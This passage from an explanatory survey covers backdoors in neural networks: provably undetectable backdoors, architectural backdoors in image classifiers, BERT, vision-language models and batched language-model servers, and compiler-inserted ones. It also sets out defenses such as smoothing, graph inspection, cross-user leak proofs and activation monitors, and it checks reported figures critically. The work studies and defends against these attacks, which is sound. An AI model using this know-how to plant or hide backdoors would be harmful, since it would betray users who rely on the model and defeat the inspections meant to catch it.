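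They tested the attack on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Pictures | Network | Clean accuracy, noisy copy | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
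| SVHN | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The accuracy figures are a problem for the claim of undetectability. On SVHN, the noisy ResNet-18 was right 94.3% of the time and the backdoored one 85.2%. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell them apart by running them on ordinary images, which is an efficient test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers become wider and gives no definite guarantee for a network of any particular size. But the proof doesn't protect the attacker from detection in several of these experiments. The vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy,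 are much better evidence for the attack.

Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers ignored the sign of each difference and did only ten runs per setting.

The choice of honest model matters here too. Comparing the weights with the originals would show that the last layers had changed, but not whether the change included a backdoor. Honest publishers have no obvious reason to add noise to a finished classifier, so a cautious user could reject the changed model whether or not it has a backdoor.

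A trained network represents features of its input as directions in its internal activations. The attack in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) uses directions the network has already learned instead of adding a foreign one. To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to tell a backdoored network from one whose directions all arose naturally, without knowing how the weights of either kind are distributed. The paper conjectures that this is intractable in practice but does not prove it.

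### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

All these guarantees would fail against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July 2026 that some backdoors can stay hidden even from such an inspector. These backdoors are statistically undetectable because the backdoored and clean models have almost the same probability distribution.

The result covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, which reduces $n$ numbers to a smaller set of $m$ numbers. The later layers can be trained, but they must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness of pixels. The honest model is trained in exactly the same way as the backdoored one and differs only in how the trainer draws the random first layer.

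Someone with the key to this backdoor can take any input and find a second, clearly different input that the network maps to almost the same output. Such a pair is called a collision. They could alter a photograph of a mango substantially and barely change the network's output, but they couldn't choose a new label for it, such as banana. Collisions could still do harm in a system that compares pictures, for example by causing false matches. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find collisions whose outputs are nearly as close, assuming that a lattice problem called learning with errors is hard. A trainer could therefore also use the key to prove who made a model.

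In an analogy for the proof, the network's first layer is a lock, and the change that causes collisions is a key. An honest trainer picks a lock at random. A dishonest trainer picks a key first and then a random lock that it opens. If every lock had the same number of keys, both methods would produce exactly the same mix of locks. The dishonest method picks layers with more keys slightly too often, but Bogdanov and colleagues show that the number of keys varies very little. Honestly trained networks have such collisions too, but nobody knows where they are.

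Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest advantage that any test can have, however much computing it uses. If the distance is 0.01, a test on a model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored is right with probability at most

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.01 = 0.505,$$

or 50.5% of the time. An inspector with several models from the same supplier might do better. Ten independently made models, all honest or all backdoored, could raise the advantage to at most 0.1 and the share of right answers to 55%.

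Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the distance in this theorem is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. A distance of 0.01 would then require a first layer that reduces every 10,000 numbers to one, which would discard most of the information in the picture.

The inspector's advantage is therefore small but not negligible under the 2022 definition. A quick test comes close to the limit, because the weights in a backdoored first layer are on average slightly too small in magnitude. In one experiment, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. The squares of its weights should add up to about 200,704 in a clean network and about 200,448 in a strongly backdoored one, with a standard deviation of about 634 in both. An inspector who checked which side of the midpoint the sum fell on would be right about 58% of the time.

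That experiment used a network that turns pictures of clothes into lists of numbers, because the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary ten-way classifier, whose last layers must narrow to ten outputs. In separate tests on a single layer, the planted collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best ones three simple search methods found. But the statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think they may still be too hard to detect in practice, but leave the question open.

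| Backdoor | Honest model for comparison | What it grants | Tests that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | the same model without the checker | a chosen answer | efficient, outputs only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | the same training with honest random numbers | the opposite answer | efficient, full access |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | an honestly trained network, also obfuscated | a chosen answer | efficient, full access |
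| Choudhary and colleagues | a noisy copy of the clean classifier | one label chosen in advance | efficient, full access |
| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | a network with only naturally learned directions | control through a learned direction | a conjecture only |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | the same training with an honest first layer | collisions, but no chosen label | all tests, with a small advantage allowed |

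### How much the proofs rule out

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build some classifier backdoors that no efficient test will detect. This result is narrower than their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. Their theorems do not cover backdoors planted by the usual data poisoning or fine-tuning, and practical detectors find many of those. The theorems do rule out a detector that works on every model, so passing an inspection cannot prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean.

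### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors can't be found, users may still be able to make them harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues examined three ways to do this.

One defense is to verify the training, including the random numbers it uses. The customer could supply those numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Verification also helps only a customer who knows exactly what training to order and needs only someone else's computers, because a customer who is paying for expertise has no fixed procedure to check.

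Fine-tuning takes less computation but is less reliable. It can't remove the signature backdoor, because the user has no inputs with a valid signature. On all other inputs the checker doesn't affect the output, so training doesn't change it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be rebuilt, at a similar size and with one more layer, so that fine-tuning doesn't change it. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that no small change to a single weight affects its output. A user would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect, but would be less likely to notice if only the checker stayed fixed while the rest of the network learned.

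Choudhary and colleagues had mixed results when they fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers on 1% of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, but stayed at 99% or more for the ConvNet and the vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

The third method, smoothing, leaves the model alone. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. If the model's output $h$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the smoothed output $\bar h$ satisfies

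$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for any two inputs. If $\sigma$ is 40 times the size of the change that activates the backdoor, that change can move the output by less than 0.1. This holds for every model, however cleverly somebody has tampered with it.

Smoothing also blurs differences between inputs that the model needs to make accurate predictions. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the limit on a trigger's effect but also doubles the limit on how much accuracy the model may lose. The theorem about accuracy applies only if the correct answer changes gradually with the input. A user who isn't sure of this can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on ordinary test data.

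An attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input. Smoothing therefore works best against faint triggers, and a bright sticker may change the image too much for it to work. Smoothing stops small changes to the input from having large effects, so it also doesn't prevent the collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues, in which a large change has almost no effect.

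## The first architectural backdoors in image classifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 signature checker was an extra component in a network's architecture. In June of that year, Bober-Irizar and colleagues published an attack on image classifiers that relied on the architecture alone. They wanted a backdoor that would still work after the user threw away all the attacker's weights. They found only two related works, the signature checker and a 2021 attack that inserted a payload into a compiled network.

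In Bober-Irizar and colleagues' scenario, the attacker plants the backdoor only through the network's definition, using components that ordinary networks also contain. The attacker can't run other code on the user's computer, change the weights once the user has the model, or prevent the user from training any trainable part of it.

### A path with nothing to learn

Suppose the second supermarket copies the fruit classifier's architecture and trains it from scratch. Any operations without weights will be the same after training as before.

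The attack adds a side path, made only of such fixed operations, from the photograph to a later part of the network. This path adds almost nothing to the network's calculations for an ordinary photograph, but when the trigger is present, it adds numbers large enough to overwhelm everything the network has computed about the fruit.

The side path has to start at the photograph because the attacker doesn't know what weights the user will end up with. After a few learned layers, the photograph has become a list of numbers whose meaning depends on those weights. Even two training runs on the same data can put the same feature in different places, so a fixed detector there would have no stable pattern to match.

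Training can still defeat the side path indirectly. If the path reacts to many ordinary photographs, it causes errors during training, and the layers after it can learn to cancel it out. The researchers' first version reacted to a plain white patch, which many ordinary pictures contain. A second version reacted to a small checkerboard and worked much better. The backdoor therefore survives partly because its trigger hardly ever appears in the user's data. Kurita and colleagues' rare-word triggers survived fine-tuning for the same reason.

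### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their attack with BadNets and with Hong and colleagues' hand-edited weights in all three settings.

For direct use, they trained 50 CIFAR-10 networks with each attack. They kept the one with the highest ratio of clean to triggered accuracy, as long as its clean accuracy was at least 75%.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
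|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

BadNets and the architectural backdoor both reduced the network's accuracy to that of guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes. Choosing the best of 50 is realistic, since an attacker could do the same before publishing a network, but it means the table doesn't show how well each attack usually works. If the user will keep the weights, these results give an attacker no reason to change the architecture, because BadNets worked just as well and reduced clean accuracy slightly less.

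The architectural backdoor has an advantage once the user starts training. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker published a network for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor faded gradually and the hand-edited one disappeared after a single pass through the data, while the architectural backdoor kept working. In contrast, Hong and colleagues had found that their hand-edited backdoors kept success rates of at least 88% after fine-tuning. The results may differ because the Belgian signs were a new task, and training on a new task may change the weights more than further training on the old one.

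In the last setting, the attacker's network classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and the user retrained the architecture from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. The researchers first checked that all three backdoors worked. (The published paper says that their "triggered accuracy" was above 90%, which would mean that they had failed. The 2022 preprint has "backdoor success rate", which makes sense.)

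As expected, after retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and hand-edited networks no more than it affected a network that had never had a backdoor. The network with the architectural backdoor did no better than chance when the trigger was present. In one example, it identified four different people as Will Smith, each with 100% confidence. The backdoor also made the network less confident on ordinary photographs. Without the trigger, its confidence on one of the four faces was 37%, compared with 91% for a network without a backdoor.

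They retrained each network 50 times on the faces, and did the same with CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The architectural backdoor survived on all three datasets. These results are better evidence for the attack than the table because they cover the whole range of runs, and an attacker can't choose the best of 50 networks if the user does the training.

### Why the attacker couldn't choose the answer

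The attack was untargeted. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer computes every output in the same way, and only the learned weights determine which one means "banana" and which means "mango". An attacker who disrupts the calculation before the last layer doesn't know which answer will come out. A retrained network may well give the same answer for every triggered picture, as with Will Smith, but that answer depends on the training, and during fine-tuning it sometimes changed from one pass through the data to the next.

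Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a targeted version, in which the architecture treated one output differently from the others. After retraining from scratch, this version produced the chosen output every time. They didn't pursue it, because such an output layer is unusual and much easier to spot. The attacker could also choose only a position in the list of outputs, while a supermarket that retrains the classifier decides which fruit goes in that position.

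The researchers had less success finding backdoored architectures automatically. They modified a program that searches for good network designs so that it would favour designs that did badly when the trigger was present. The trigger hardly affected the resulting networks, and within a few passes of fine-tuning it had no effect. The researchers suspected that the program could only produce designs too simple to contain a working backdoor.

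### From observed survival to proof

The backdoor survived in the networks the researchers trained, but the experiments did not show that it always would, since the later layers could in principle learn to cancel it. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap. The team, which included four of the researchers behind the first attack, acknowledged that the original backdoor could detect only a checkerboard, worked only some of the time and slightly reduced clean accuracy, and that training could disable it.

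Their new detectors consist of fixed logic that gives a definite yes or no, and they can recognise any pattern the attacker chooses. In the version for which they prove survival, a "yes" completely determines the network's output. If $c$ is that output, then

$$F_\Theta(x) = c \quad \text{for all weights } \Theta, \text{ whenever } \mathcal{P}(x) = 1.$$

Training only changes the value of $\Theta$, and the statement holds for every value, so training cannot remove the backdoor.

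Even a user who knows the trigger can't train it away. Suppose the supermarket discovers the sticker and fine-tunes the classifier on stickered mangoes with the label "mango", as in the repair that comes with Neural Cleanse. Since the output for these pictures is $c$ whatever the weights are, changing the weights doesn't change the loss:

$$\nabla_\Theta\, \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), z) = 0.$$

The network gets every one of these pictures wrong, and the training algorithm has no direction in which to improve.

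The proof, however, assumes that the detector recognises the trigger and almost nothing else, that the user keeps the whole architecture, and that the picture reaches the detector unchanged. Both papers added the trigger to the pictures digitally, and neither tested a printed checkerboard in front of a camera. Angle and lighting would alter the printed pattern, so a detector that requires an exact match may well miss it.

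### Twelve types

Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by three features. A backdoor can detect its trigger with operations alone or with stored constants as well. The resulting signal can travel along a separate path, through the network's own layers, or partly along each. The attack can be targeted or untargeted. This gives $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ types. The original attack is the type that uses operations alone, sends its signal along a separate path, and is untargeted.

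Childress and colleagues also list twelve categories, which they describe as adapted from this scheme. Their categories differ and include backdoors that enter through a compiler or automated design, so "the twelve types" can refer to either list.

Langford and colleagues built each of their twelve types of backdoor into a standard network, ResNet-18, and trained it on CIFAR-10. Every attack succeeded 100% of the time with no loss of clean accuracy. Eleven made the network between 3.5% and 8% slower. The other, a targeted backdoor whose signal travelled through the network's own layers, made it take about 115 times as long, which any user would notice.

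They also trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point, and the final weights were bit-for-bit identical. This is a serious problem for white-box detectors that analyse only weights. Comparing a model's weights with those of a clean original can expose direct edits, but it would show no difference here.

An attacker can also add such a backdoor to a finished network. The researchers tried this with a ResNet-18 that had a clean accuracy of 92.96%. An exact detector left accuracy unchanged, while the least exact detectors lowered it to 90.76% at worst.

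### Whether people notice

Users could still find the backdoor by reading the code that defines the network. To see how likely this is, Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates in fields related to machine learning.

In the first part of the study, which did not mention backdoors, participants looked at the code of two architectures for a minute each and said which they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they preferred the backdoored one in 12 of 36 comparisons, or 33%. This is weak evidence of how backdoors affected their choices, because the two architectures in a pair were different designs. For example, seven of ten participants preferred a clean ResNet to a backdoored AlexNet, but they might have done so without the backdoor. The participants' reasons, which are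 more informative, included simplicity, coding style and familiarity with a design. The few who remarked on a backdoor quickly dismissed it.

In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor was and told the participants that the code might contain one. The participants had two minutes for each architecture. The table covers the six architectures that had a backdoor.

| Architecture | Times examined | Backdoor identified |
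|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| All six | 30 | 11 |

The 37% in the paper's abstract is 11 out of 30. The body of the paper instead reports that participants identified backdoors in 10 of 55 cases, or 18%. The architecture had no backdoor in 25 of those cases, so the right number to divide by is 30. The paper's table also gives a total of 10, but its rows add up to 11.

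Participants found the backdoors in EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt in 8 of 11 attempts, but those in the other four architectures in only 3 of 19. The Swin Transformer code used letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary "x", much like Li and colleagues' text triggers. The code editor displayed a warning about these letters, but only one participant in six found the backdoor.

Participants also raised false alarms in 10 of the 25 clean cases, and they were unsure about half of the backdoors they found. They most often suspected a harmless piece of code that downloads trained weights from a link. Langford and colleagues point out that this suspicion was reasonable, since the downloaded weights could contain a backdoor of their own.

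They say the study is too small for meaningful statistics and call its results "anecdotal evidence". Two minutes is also very little time to read code that can be thousands of lines long. A paid auditor would presumably do better, but most people who download an architecture don't read its code.

In January 2024, the researchers gave the same six architectures to two chatbots. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) found almost nothing. Google's Bard found about half of the backdoors in response to one of the prompts, but it also listed harmless components. Only Bard's results therefore support the claim in the paper's abstract that language models outperform humans. Both systems are long out of date, so the test doesn't show how well a current model would do.

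### Figures that need checking

Childress and colleagues make these results sound stronger in their survey. They write that Langford and colleagues' backdoor still had a success rate of 96.2% after retraining on clean data from ImageNet, a large image collection, while a BadNets backdoor's rate fell below 2%. They also write that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed the backdoor.

Neither statement matches the 2024 version of the paper, which reports no retraining on ImageNet and whose reviewers were students. The 96.2% figure would also be odd for a backdoor that had a proof of survival and had succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. The survey cites the later version, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, so anyone quoting these claims should check them there first.

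The survey also credits Bober-Irizar and colleagues with an experiment in which cutting out the malicious branch reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 2%. Neither their paper nor its preprint contains this experiment, so the figure is not evidence of how well cutting out the branch works. It is still a sensible repair, since it removes the backdoor.

### Inspecting the architecture

Since retraining doesn't help, a user has to look for the backdoor in the architecture. This is easier because the backdoor's trigger detector needs data that an attacker can interpret without knowing the weights. Langford and colleagues point out that a typical network has such data in only a few places: the original input, the final output, and sometimes the output of pretrained layers that the user leaves unchanged.

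The supermarket's inspector can therefore check the classifier without understanding all of it, by following the photograph to the first trainable layer and looking for anything else that uses it on the way. The final output needs the same check, because one backdoor in the user study, in GoogLeNet, worked only on the network's outputs. One participant in eight found it. Some harmless code also handles the photograph directly, such as the steps that rescale its colours, and participants often suspected those steps too.

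Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the compiled computational graph, since an attacker can hide an operation among hundreds of lines of source code. The inspector should look at the graph after all compiler optimisations, since these can change it. One popular program for drawing networks shows only the components that have weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors.

It is hard to tell whether a large network contains a backdoor, even from its graph. A harmless part of the graph of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. Comparing a suspicious graph with a published design, as the TrojAI organisers suggested, can also produce false alarms. For example, the version of ResNet-18 in a standard software library differs from the original description, and a popular community version differs from both. Childress and colleagues add that automatic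 comparisons can miss backdoors spread over many layers.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed the simpler rule of rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output. Taken literally, this rule would miss their own attack, because its side path rejoins the network before the output. A stricter rule from Langford and colleagues would ban long runs of operations without weights, except for known harmless ones. They don't expect a list of forbidden patterns to work, since an attacker can build the same logic in thousands of ways.

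For small networks, a program can sometimes prove that no slight change to a given picture will activate a hidden branch. Childress and colleagues report that in networks with more than roughly ten million weights, such methods run out of time or memory, or become too imprecise. A sticker can also change a picture by more than the proof allows for.

### Disabling the backdoor without finding it

Langford and colleagues also suggest that users add one layer before the untrusted model's input and another after its output, and train both along with the rest of the network. The first layer changes every picture in a way that depends on its learned weights, so the attacker's sticker no longer looks like the trigger when it reaches the detector. The backdoor is still in the network, but the attacker doesn't know what would activate it.

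This defence exploits the weakness in the survival proof, which holds only if the picture reaches the detector unchanged. It also requires much less work than auditing an architecture. However, there is little evidence for it. Langford and colleagues write in one place that it disrupts the backdoors while preserving accuracy, and in another that it partially disables them and slightly reduces performance, but they give no figures for either claim. The defence would also be useless to someone who runs a finished model without training it, because the new layers must be trained to work with the model.

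Another defence is to filter the input, which works the same way wherever the backdoor is stored. Bober-Irizar and colleagues expected two existing filters to stop their attack, because its trigger is a small patch and both filters look for patches that influence the answer too much. These filters would be less effective against a trigger spread faintly over the whole picture, which an architectural backdoor could also use.

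### Knowing where the architecture came from

Langford and colleagues consider the best protection to be provenance, a reliable record of who made each part of a model. They argue that these records should cover architectures and individual components as well as data and weights. If someone downloads signed weights but copies the network's code from a stranger's page, the architecture remains unverified.

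They compare the problem to an argument the computer scientist Ken Thompson made in 1984. Thompson pointed out that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean, so a user has to trust the people who wrote the software. For a well-known architecture, a user can get the code from its original developers or write it from the published description. For a new design from an unfamiliar publisher, the user has to inspect the code even if it is signed.

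## Architectural backdoors in language models, compilers and shared servers

The architectural backdoors described so far were all in image classifiers. In 2024, Miah and Bi presented what they call the first white-box architectural backdoor in language processing. They added it to BERT and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The trigger is one or more common English words. When a text contains it, the altered architecture adds strong random noise to the numbers inside the network, and the classifier loses the information it had about the text.

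| Task | Possible answers | BERT, clean accuracy | BERT, triggered accuracy | DistilBERT, triggered accuracy | Share of BERT's advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 92.6% | 23.6% | 22.0% | 9% |
| AG News | 4 | 92.8% | 34.1% | 34.4% | 13% |
| Financial News | 20 | 86.2% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 5% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 94.0% | 54.4% | 57.6% | 10% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 90.9% | 60.9% | 60.2% | 27% |

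The backdoor changed clean accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Miah and Bi list the weaker results on two-way tasks as a limitation, but guessing is also right more often on those tasks. The last column allows for this by computing

$$\frac{\text{triggered accuracy} - \text{guessing}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{guessing}}.$$

By this measure, the noise did about as much damage on SST-2 as on Emotion. Only the IMDB result is clearly weaker.

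An attacker can use the noise to scramble the model's answer, but not to choose it. If the supermarket sorted its customers' comments with this model, an attacker could make the sorting useless for comments with the trigger, but could not make the model label every complaint as praise. The models are also small, with 109 million weights in BERT and 66 million in DistilBERT, although the paper's title calls them large language models.

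To check that the answers were really random, Miah and Bi ran each text through the model several times and computed the Shannon entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave answer $i$. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that splits evenly between two answers scores 1. They counted a text as randomised if it scored above 0.5. This is a low bar, because a model that gives the same answer in 85% of runs scores 0.61. On SST-2, however, the average for triggered texts was 0.97, so most of the answers were close to coin tosses.

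This test might also expose the backdoor to an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. Ordinary texts scored slightly above zero (0.03 to 0.06 on average for BERT), so the backdoored model sometimes changed its answer even without the trigger. A normal classifier gives the same answer to the same text nearly every time, so an inspector could run a few thousand ordinary reviews twice and look for changed answers.

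Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.5% of the training data lowered accuracy on inputs containing the trigger more than the architectural backdoor did on AG News and IMDB, but not on Emotion. Fine-tuning on a related dataset largely removed the effect of the poisoning but hardly changed the effect of the architectural backdoor.

ONION, the filter that deletes improbable words, partly worked against this attack, raising triggered accuracy to 82% on AG News and 85% on IMDB. Miah and Bi write that the attack remained effective on Emotion and Financial News with a "slight increase" in triggered accuracy, but on Financial News it rose from about 9% to 55%. A filter that removes a word and measures the change in the classifier's confidence had no effect, because the confidence was random too.

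They also built a small text classifier from scratch. Its results are hard to trust because adding the backdoor reportedly raised clean accuracy on AG News from 85% to as much as 100%. The most likely explanation is a very small test set.

### Reading and changing other users' answers

All the backdoors described so far change the model's response to the input that contains the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that affects other people's requests.

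The attack on shared servers exploits batching. A graphics processor works most efficiently when it does the same calculation on many inputs at once, so a server collects requests from several users, runs them through the model together, and sends each user their own answer. The requests should never influence one another, but an attacker who can change the architecture can add operations that copy numbers from one user's part of the batch to another's.

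If a company downloads such a model and offers it to customers, the attacker can sign up as a customer and send a request that contains the trigger. Only the attacker's request needs the trigger, so searching the other customers' requests for it would find nothing.

Küchler and colleagues describe three attacks. "Get" gives the attacker the answer meant for another user. "Set" sends another user an answer the attacker controls. Both work every time the trigger activates them, because they only copy data. Neither reveals what the other user asked. To learn the question, the attacker needs "steer", which shifts the model's internal numbers to make some kinds of answer more likely, such as answers that begin by repeating the question.

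Steering doesn't always work. The researchers tried seven versions of it on three language models, with 100 texts each. The table gives the best version for each model, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets.

| What the model should do | Gemma (2 billion weights) | Qwen2-VL (2 billion) | Apertus (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 88% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
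| Refuse to help | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The worst versions did no better than the unmodified model, but an attacker can test every version and publish the best.

The attacker doesn't control which requests share a batch, so it is hard to spy on a particular person but much easier to eavesdrop on whoever happens to be in the same batch. Küchler and colleagues think code review may deter a rogue employee at a leading AI company. They worry more about third parties who convert popular models to other formats and upload them again.

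### A proof that users can't affect each other

Finding an unknown trigger is hard, but the supermarket can rule out this attack without finding one by showing that no user's data can reach another user's answer. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that does this by following the computational graph.

The program labels every number in a user's input with that user's position in the batch. The weights get no label, since they belong to no user. The program then goes through the graph one operation at a time. If an operation combines several numbers, the result gets all of their labels.

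Keeping a full list of labels for every number would take too much memory, so the program stores only the lowest and the highest. When it combines two numbers with labels $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$, the result gets

$$(\min(a_1,a_2),\ \max(b_1,b_2)).$$

A number that depends only on user 3 has the label $(3,3)$. If an operation mixes it with something from user 5, the result has the label $(3,5)$, and the two different values reveal the leak. Later operations can't erase this difference, because they never raise the minimum or lower the maximum. If every number in user 3's final answer has the label $(3,3)$, nobody else's input can have influenced that answer, whatever the trigger is.

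The researchers ran the program on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither verdict. To get a verdict, a file first had to pass several checks, for example that the model used batching and that the program had a rule for each of the model's operations.

None of the 269 leaks appears to be deliberate. They come from a standard method of saving memory, which rounds numbers to 256 levels between the lowest and highest values in the batch. Suppose one user's numbers lie between −1 and 1. If they are processed alone, the levels are 0.008 apart. If another user's request in the same batch contains a 10, the levels must cover −1 to 10 and are 0.043 apart, so the first user's numbers become less precise and the calculation changes slightly. Küchler and colleagues say this may be difficult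 to exploit, but it still breaks the separation between users.

The proof covers only the input sizes that the program checked, so an attacker could build a backdoor that activates at another size. A company therefore has to check every version it runs. In the study, checking a model took less than 30 minutes. The proof also does not cover backdoors that change only the answer to the request containing the trigger, such as Miah and Bi's, and it assumes that neither the server nor the compiler is malicious.

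### Vision-language models and a harder code review

In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues extended architectural backdoors to models that handle both pictures and text, in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Their tests covered answering questions about pictures, generating pictures and searching for them. Unlike the noise in BERT, these backdoors push the model towards a particular kind of output, such as a refusal or a favoured car brand.

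They also repeated Langford and colleagues' code-review study with 14 reviewers, of whom 11 were students (ten of them doctoral) and three worked in industry. Each reviewer saw a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. This is a better comparison than the earlier study's, which paired architectures of different designs.

The reviewers first had 15 minutes to say which version of each model they preferred, without being told about backdoors. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten chose the backdoored BLIP. That is 18 choices out of 28, not far from the 14 expected by chance, and nobody raised a security concern. Briglia and colleagues then told them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

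Reviewers succeeded in only one of 28 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 in the earlier study, even though they had only the relevant files to read. The extra code made up 1% to 1.5% of each file. With 14 people and five minutes, the study can't show how well a professional audit would do, and the researchers say it supports only qualitative conclusions.

Since people did so badly, Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that measures how much a model's activations change direction from one layer to the next as it runs. The monitor learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that depart from it. It should detect a backdoor that suddenly pushes the activations in a new direction.

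| Model | Triggered inputs detected | False alarms on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

These false-alarm rates are a problem if triggers are rare. If one request in 1,000 contained the trigger, then out of 100,000 requests to Qwen3-VL, the monitor would catch all 100 triggered ones but also flag about 2,600 others. Only one alarm in 27 would be real, and for BLIP only about one in 109.

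On Qwen3-VL, the monitor could also identify the word that contributed most to the alarm, and this was the trigger in 499 of the 500 cases. This could help distinguish real attacks from false alarms, since a real trigger would presumably keep coming up while false alarms would point to many different words.

### Backdoors that a compiler adds

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular kind of chip, and a malicious compiler can add a backdoor by changing the model slightly during translation. The reviewers had the file that contained the backdoor, but inspecting the model's code can't reveal a backdoor that the compiler adds.

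*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with TVM, a widely used compiler. The training data, the weights and the architecture were all clean, but the compiler added a trigger detector that replaced the model's answer with the attacker's. The attack worked on every triggered input and never changed the answer to a clean one. The infected models included a BERT text classifier. This was two years before Miah and Bi's paper, so their claim to be first holds only for backdoors in the architecture as its designer writes it.

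A black-box detector would have to guess the trigger. For images, Clifford and colleagues put the trigger's strength at 300 bits, or about $10^{90}$ possibilities. For text, it was just over 22 bits, or about 4.8 million possibilities. That makes the text trigger unlikely to appear by accident, and it didn't occur once in Wikipedia. But an inspector who knew its general style could try 4.8 million texts in 80 minutes at 1,000 a second.

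A white-box detector would have to analyze the compiled program. In the infected BERT, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. Clifford and colleagues consider it intractable in general to find such a backdoor without knowing the exact attack. Inspecting the final graph, as Langford and colleagues advise, doesn't help much, because the compiler can turn the whole model into machine code.

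Changing the input is a more promising defense. The image trigger had to match exactly, so compressing a picture or adding faint random noise could disable it. A user could also run the model on a picture with and without noise and compare the answers, which doubles the computation. But an attacker could design a trigger that still works after such changes. Clifford and colleagues therefore advise users of safety-critical models to reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

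Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model in which these changes switch on a backdoor, even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. The model behaves normally in tests before compilation, so the compiled version also needs testing.

### Edits to an exported model

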